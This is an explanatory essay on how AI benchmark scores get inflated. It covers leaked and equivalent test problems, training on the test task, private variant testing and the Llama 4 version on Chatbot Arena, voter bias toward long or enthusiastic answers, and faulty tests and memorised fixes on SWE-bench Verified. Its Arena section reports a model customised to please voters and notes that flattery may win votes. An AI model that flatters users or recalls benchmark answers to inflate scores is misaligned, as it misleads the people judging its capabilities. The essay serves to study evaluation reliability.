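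That is a small rise for such a large leak. If the model had memorised the answers to 49.5% of the puzzles, its score should have risen by 0.495 × (1 − 0.284), or 35 points, by the formula in section 2. It rose by 4.5 points, and some of that may reflect better reasoning, since the score had risen by ten points in the previous stage, where the team found no copies. A model probably has less chance to memorise an answer when it is only rewarded for getting it right than when it reads a worked solution.

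Ettinger and colleagues also found that leaks do not always raise scores. They trained two versions of the model on 100 billion tokens, one with the leaked benchmark material and one without. The leaks raised scores on some reading and mathematics tests but made no difference on others. All of GSM8K had leaked, but the version trained without the leaked material scored higher on it, possibly because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. The comparison probably overstates the leak's effect on the reading test DROP, because the clean-up also removed over 60,000 DROP training examples, which developers may legitimately use.

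Most developers remove test questions by searching for shared text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 looked for matching strings of 50 characters, and others look for runs of about 13 words. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the equivalents they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. These rates are low partly because the Allen Institute had already filtered the data, which would have removed many of the easy cases. But no search for shared text could have matched the string of 0s and 1s with the list of whole numbers.

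Some developers now compare meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items by matching text, searching for near-duplicates and assessing meaning. Comparing those five million or so pairs is manageable, but pretraining data contain billions of documents.

One MBPP exercise asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the search matched it with a one-line function in another programming language. Even if a filter could find every such match, removing them all would remove much of the material in an introductory programming course.

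### Training on half a benchmark

To see whether training on equivalent problems raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on either exact copies of the problems in one half or newly written equivalents. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied step-by-step solutions. The team then tested the model on the original problems from both halves, and on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over.

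| Benchmark | Trained on | Score before (%) | Practised half (%) | Other half (%) | Related benchmark, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
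| MBPP | Equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained over 20 points even on mysteries it had not been trained on. Training on equivalent problems hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered versions lowered the model's score by more than eight points. Training on passages that were close to the test problems but not equivalent to them produced no real gain, so a shared topic alone doesn't explain the improvement.

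The score also depended on which model wrote the solutions. After the same amount of training, the model reached about 82% on MuSR with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini and about 86% with solutions from Opus 4.5. Part of the gain therefore came from imitating a strong model's reasoning, which equivalent problems found on the web would not always include.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that practice helps with the rest of the benchmark but mostly not with related ones. The evidence that practice doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak. On True Detective, the benchmark related to MuSR, Olmo scored 28%, and guessing would give about 24%, so the test was probably too hard to show a modest improvement. The benchmark related to ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, a set of short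 Python problems, is much closer to MBPP, and Olmo's HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points after training on MBPP equivalents.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a test problem were equivalents, or about 4 per 10,000 training items for each problem. The team reproduced this rate with MuSR, for which Olmo's data had no equivalents. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four equivalents for each of 125 mysteries, then fine-tuned three models for ten passes through the data. The table shows gains over the same model trained on clean data.

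| Model | Trained on | Gain on practised half (points) | Gain on other half (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Equivalents | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Copies | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Equivalents | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Copies | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Equivalents | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Copies | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |

Equivalents raised scores on unpractised mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. However, the rate of 4 per 10,000 comes from basic programming exercises, which are far more common online than most test problems. Murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training data, because the team added equivalents for 125 of them at once. Olmo's result is the least certain of the three. It started at about 50%, the score expected from guessing between each mystery's two suspects. After five passes, equivalents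 had not helped it with unpractised mysteries, and part of the later gap appeared because the model trained on clean data got worse.

### From small models to the frontier

This effect could be larger or smaller in leading models. Their developers train on more data and often have models rewrite existing text, which creates many equivalents of test problems. But leading models already solve most problems on many benchmarks, so practice can add less, and any equivalents are spread through a vast amount of other text.

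Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this kind of dilution by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to ordinary training text. Models trained on ten or fewer copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

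The high scores came from memory, and they fell back to nearly zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Sampling more randomly, so that a model more often picks a word other than its first choice, also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a recited solution.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, and the additional fresh text made the contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions they had memorised. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test but worsened them for models trained on more, apparently because these lost the memorised solutions faster than they learned general methods.

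These models gained nothing on altered problems, whereas Olmo gained over 20 points on new mysteries. This is probably because models this small cannot do competition mathematics at all and could only memorise, while a model with some ability can learn a method from examples. Neither experiment gives a figure for a leading model in 2026, but they suggest that a few stray copies of test questions early in training matter much less than concentrated practice near the end.

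### Practising for the type of test

Training a model for the kind of test it will face can also raise its score, even if the training data includes none of the questions or their equivalents. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Sports officials did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

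From late 2023, developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer examples to pretraining data and choosing the data mixture by benchmark results. To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models using the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the level of computation below which models score no better than chance, and r is the accuracy expected from chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, and the advantage fell to half a point on both tests.

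Another experiment separated the effect of familiarity with the question format from the effect of leaked questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in this format. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

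The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the practice material included about 600,000 worked mathematics problems, which could teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the format of the test. The result shows that older models could catch up with newer ones after extra training, but people who used the models as released would still have got more correct answers from the newer ones.

Some researchers now openly match training data to tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any question, so the method mostly selects relevant documents rather than copies of the tests.

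Familiarity also affects comparisons between reasoning models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several versions that other teams had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' reported scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel briefly trained every model, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost disappeared, but a version trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, which suggests that it had learned more than the format. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, similar training raised models with initially low scores to about the accuracy of doctors, so an unfamiliar format can also make a score too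 low.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, therefore propose giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them, and find that different benchmarks then rank models more consistently. *Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to argue that, under current rules, at least one developer could always do better by changing its training strategy. When all models receive the same task-specific training, there is a single stable outcome, in which models rank by their underlying quality. The proposal suits a company choosing a model to train further. It is less useful to someone buying access to a finished model, and outsiders cannot apply it to models they cannot retrain.

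### A statistical check on leading models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for inflation in leading models using only their published scores. They compared results on the 2025 AIME with results on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems. Only models released after the exam in February 2025 could have trained on its questions. If that training had helped, these models should have done better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. The team estimated

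logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γL

where L is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points mean more. A positive γ would mean that later models did unusually well on the AIME.

With 90 data points, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If there were no real shift, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The team found no clear evidence of inflation but could not rule out a modest amount. The test also cannot detect training that raises both scores, such as general practice on competition problems. Even a clearly positive γ could have had a cause other than inflation, such as newer training methods that helped more with the harder exam.

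### Inflation or ordinary learning

Most of what models gain from training on equivalents is a gain in the valid score V, because it also appears on the unpractised half of the benchmark. Only the extra gain on the practised half is inflation as section 1 defines it. In the experiment with realistic rates, this extra gain was 5.5 points for Olmo and between 3 and 4 points for the two Qwen models. Exact copies inflated scores by 23 to 32 points.

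Whether the gain in V is worth having depends on what people want to infer from the score. Researchers use MuSR, whose invented murder mysteries have little practical use in themselves, as a sign that a model can reason through a long text. If practice improves only its handling of such mysteries, the proxy gap widens. MBPP's exercises, such as sorting records or combining lists, are closer to programmers' work. People learn to program by practising on similar problems, and Olmo's improvement on HumanEval suggests that its practice also helped beyond MBPP.

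Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, which is that models could be useful even if their learning were largely shallow, if developers put every common task into the training data. They describe benchmark gains as partly shallow, but caution that their results do not prove the gains are illusory. The objection is strongest for tasks that many people have written about, and weaker for a company's own procedures or an unusual programming language, for which there is little training data.

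They recommend reporting each target benchmark alongside a related one on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the target score rises, the improvement is probably shallow. Their own experiments followed this recommendation only for HumanEval, where the gain carried over to the related benchmark.

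## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing which model and which result to show

A developer can raise a published score without further training by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The practice is easiest to study on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Visitors write their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak.

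### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's voting procedure. A visitor types a question and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The site uses votes rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to get different people to mark to the same standard.

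A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength ξ, chosen so that the formula fits the recorded votes as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

The published rating R is the same strength on the scale that chess players use:

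P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With a 39-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of the votes that pick a winner between the two, leaving Kimi K3 with about 44%.

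Ratings also have a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. 凤凰网 reported that in early September 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 1507 points, plus or minus five, after 27,189 votes. The second model was two points behind, a gap too small to rank them reliably.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. The launch statement, which Willison reproduced on a blog about language models, advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That rating put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

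After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena then tested the version Meta had released. AIChief (2025) reported that by 11 April the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. On an index that combines other benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of 101 at its launch.

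Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Chatbot Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the model's name there included "Experimental". LMArena said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

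LMArena also changed its rules. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a launch rating for a model not yet generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the rating until it has tested the released version.

The Chatbot Arena score of 1417 was probably a fair rating of the experimental Llama 4 model, but it was misleading about the released one. The 25% FrontierMath score OpenAI announced was similarly misleading about the version of o3 that people could buy.

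### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often developers tested models privately on Arena. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on the site. The team collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their developers using the models' answers about their identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before the Llama 4 release, Google had ten, and the start-up Reka had one. The team found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests, so they could release the best variant without disclosing the others.

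Arena replied to the paper that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, and it said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. These points are a good answer to the charge that Arena formally reserved private testing for a few companies. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. It did not dispute that developers could keep poor results private.

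### The best of several equal models

Publishing the best of several results raises a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters n copies of one model. Their ratings will differ because different people vote on them. If the rating errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the higher of two ratings will on average be 0.56σ above the true one, and the excess grows with n. The last two columns of the table give the excess in rating points for two margins of error, taking the margin as 1.96σ.

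| Copies tested | Average excess of the best | Margin of ±20 | Margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 16 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 23 | 6 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. But a developer who published only the higher rating would still have gained four places.

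Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, a spread the researchers had chosen. Arena's own estimate was a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the calculation above if σ is about five points.

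An eleven-point gain would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to only 51.6%. It can still matter for publicity when the leading models are closely matched. In the November 2026 ranking, it would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh place to third.

New votes also dilute the error. If the 3,000 votes from before the release end up in a pool of 27,000, an excess of 11 points shrinks to about one. The inflation from selecting a lucky score is therefore small and mostly temporary, but it is largest at launch, when the rating gets the most attention.

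Choosing among variants that really differ has a more lasting effect. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Voters would probably keep preferring the chosen variant on new questions, so most of this gain is not score inflation. Whether the variant is also better for other purposes depends on what voters reward.

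### Practice on visitors' questions

Developers whose models appear in many contests also collect many of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two categories together make 38.6%.

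Training on one month's Chatbot Arena questions can help a model with the next month's, because some questions repeat. In a sample that Cohere had received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the benefit, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data each time. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors.

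| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Arena objected that the figure doesn't apply to its leaderboard because ArenaHard uses a model as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's (98.6%). But a correlation among existing models does not show that a model trained for one test would gain as much on the other. The experiment makes a large benefit plausible but does not establish how large it would be with human voters.

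The flat MMLU scores are not enough to show, as the team concluded, that the model had learned little beyond how to please Arena's judges. MMLU tests academic knowledge, which example conversations are unlikely to add. As with Olmo 3's practice on murder mysteries, a closer comparison would use a different test of the same skill, such as conversations from another website.

### What voters reward

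Visitors tend to prefer longer answers, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by the group that then ran the site, tried to separate this preference from the quality of the content. It added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here β is a model's strength apart from style, z measures the differences in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to those differences. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The other style measures count headings, bold text and lists.

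Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other measures had a weight above 0.031. If LMSYS scaled each measure to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points, more than the gap between 1st and 22nd place in November 2026. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

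In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that very positive answers (enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones) beat neutral answers 64% of the time. The experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking after they corrected for style and tone. Tone had much less effect than length, and emojis alone made almost no difference. The analysis did not measure whether answers praised visitors or agreed with their mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence that flattery wins votes.

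The corrected ranking is now Arena's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The correction can go too far, because a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the formula may attribute some of that improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to settle it.

Correcting for style does not check whether an answer is true. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check a sample of contests, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. Visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of these contests, while the two checkers preferred it in 89% and 87%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The visitors' errors narrowed the measured gap between the models, as unreliable graders do in section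 1. Mistakes by 2026 models are probably harder for a casual reader to spot.

An Arena rating is good evidence of which answers people prefer, at least among the enthusiasts and researchers who make up much of the site's user base. It does not measure how often the answers are correct or good enough to use. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted result of any matchup, so no particular rating means that a model is good enough.

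The "both are bad" button comes closer to measuring whether users find the answers acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and estimated that an average model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of contests at the end, compared with 19.4% at the start. Their standards had risen, since the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models grew by 1.7 percentage points a month, even after adjusting for question difficulty. A model can therefore score far higher than its predecessors without satisfying more users.

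### The rules in 2026

Arena has partly adopted some of the five recommendations made by Singh and colleagues. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking, because a retired model's rating depends on older questions, while the remaining models are also rated on new ones. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release.

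The two main recommendations were to publish every private result and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena's current rules require neither. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a published rating how many variants a developer tried.

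Arena now also has more money at stake. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Choosing what to print in a launch table

Developers have even more freedom when they publish a table of benchmark scores with a new model, because they choose the tests, the settings and the rival models. Reiter (2025) describes how OpenAI's o1 scored much lower on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when Alejandro Cuadron ran it than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says that OpenAI had altered the test in a way that might be defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

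Extra attempts raise a score, as described in section 1, and they can reverse a ranking if only one model gets them. A model that solves 60% of problems on a single attempt would score 84% with two independent attempts. If a table listed that 84% beside a rival's single-attempt score of 70%, the weaker model would look better.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model computes before it answers, creates a similar problem. Arena labels many entries with this setting and sometimes with the scaffold, so Claude Opus 5 appears separately at "high" and "max". A launch table needs these labels for every model, including competitors' models.

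A table can also mislead even when every figure in it is accurate. If two equally good models take 20 tests with no ties, each will win ten on average by chance. Either developer could publish only the tests its model won. A reader can detect some of this by checking whether benchmarks from the developer's previous launch are missing from the new table.

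## SWE-bench: leaked solutions and faulty tests in the main coding benchmark

From 2024 until early 2026, AI developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, when they launched models. Leaked solutions raised scores on the benchmark, while faulty tests lowered them.

### From a bug report to a test question

Many programmers share their work on GitHub, a website that stores each project's code and the history of its changes in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer can then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

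In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned this record into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. They then ran the tests without and with the rest of each pull request's changes, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

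The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, which average 195 words and 438,000 lines respectively. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass if the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

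A weakness of the design is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, often after a discussion the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning in the exact words the programmers had settled on in the pull request.

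OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that got a 2 or 3 from even one of them. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It chose the 500 Verified tasks from the roughly 540 left, keeping as many of the long ones as possible.

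GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Some of this rise came from Verified having easier tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, so the faulty tasks in the original had understated what models could do.

The screened set was still a narrow sample of programming. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reported that the developers expected 39% of the repairs to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. Models had almost certainly seen this code in training and had probably seen many of the repairs.

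### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By February 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the cause was the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

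| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8 |
| Other | 7 | 5.1 |
| All faults | 82 | 59.4 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the most common fault. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who made the change wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A model could add the feature correctly under a different function name and still fail, because the import would stop the tests before they checked anything.

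The second fault appears in a task from sympy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI saw models fix that bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

### What the models remembered

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of leaked solutions by comparing models' results on older and newer tasks. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. Most other models also showed little difference. But models that solve so few tasks cannot have remembered many solutions, so the check provided little evidence about whether their successors had.

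In 2026 OpenAI directly tested whether models had memorized Verified tasks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human-written repair, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away in its questions. All three models reproduced parts of the original repairs or task descriptions for at least some tasks.

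Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of leaked solutions than others. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of a Django issue about a login function that queried the database when the username was missing. It produced the exact line of code added in the fix, which also covers a missing password, though the fragment didn't mention passwords. Gemini, given only a task's ID, described the bug and wrote the fix with the correct line numbers.

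Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the fix was to delete those lines, so they were already in the old code, which the model receives as part of the task. The question also mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but is weak evidence that it had memorised the fix.

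OpenAI published examples of strong recall but no count of the tasks affected. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, which is more telling than the examples. One of them, from Django, requires a setting named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a reference to Django adding a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, later than the code it was given. It may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark. The source makes no difference to the score, because either one would give the model information about the eventual fix that a programmer working on a new bug wouldn't have.

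### Scores above the ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would solve the other 418 and score 83.6%. In early 2026 this limit seemed to explain why scores had stalled at around 81%. But if GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks in its scored runs, and scored no higher than the record of 80.9%, it solved at most about 374 of the 418 sound tasks. It would then have left sound tasks unsolved, so the 83.6% limit would not explain why it scored no higher.

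Later models scored well above the ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports 95.5% for Mythos 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0%. The last column of the table gives the fewest flawed tasks each model could have passed, assuming it solved every sound one.

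| Model | Score (%) | Tasks passed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 470 | 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 478 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 480 | 62 |

Opus 5 therefore passed at least three-quarters of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

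The reviewers may have been too severe, as readers suggested in an April 2026 Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. One reader concluded from the new scores that the supposedly impossible tasks could be solved after all. This is compatible with how OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, because o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 attempts.

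A model can also pass a strict test by guessing well. The line in pylint's tests that imports `get_annotation` also imports a function called `get_visibility` from the same file. A model that follows the style of the surrounding code could well guess the right name, and OpenAI accepts that some might. In the sympy task, a model that tested the whole function might find the other two bugs and fix them unasked. Stronger models should be better at both, and would then deserve credit for passing.

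Recall is the explanation with the most direct evidence, and Anthropic tried to measure its effect. A Claude model compared every attempted repair with the human one and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it, using signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible. A simpler program searched for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models appeared to have memorised the repair, and recalculated the scores. At a fairly strict setting, which removed 8–15% of each SWE-bench version tested, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. With all tasks included, its lead on Verified was 13 points.

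Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement. The test supports that conclusion for the lead over Opus 4.6, but it is weaker evidence about the 93.9% score itself. A search for copied code would probably miss a model that remembered only the name `get_annotation` and wrote the rest of the code itself. Anthropic also noticed that the older models did worse on the suspicious tasks than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. It acknowledged that Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the harder ones.

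A model can also look up the answer during the test. Its copy of the repository may include later history, which contains the human-written fix. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page about its own runs of the benchmark, says that Epoch deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 Mini the difference was 0.1.

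The published results are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. It would help to test models on new tasks with the same faults, taken from pull requests written after their training ended. A model that guessed well would pass about as many of the new flawed tasks as of the old ones, while a model that relied on memory would fail most of the new ones. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that anyone could keep adding new issues, but the set of tasks in Verified stayed fixed.

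### Why Epoch AI had found fewer faults

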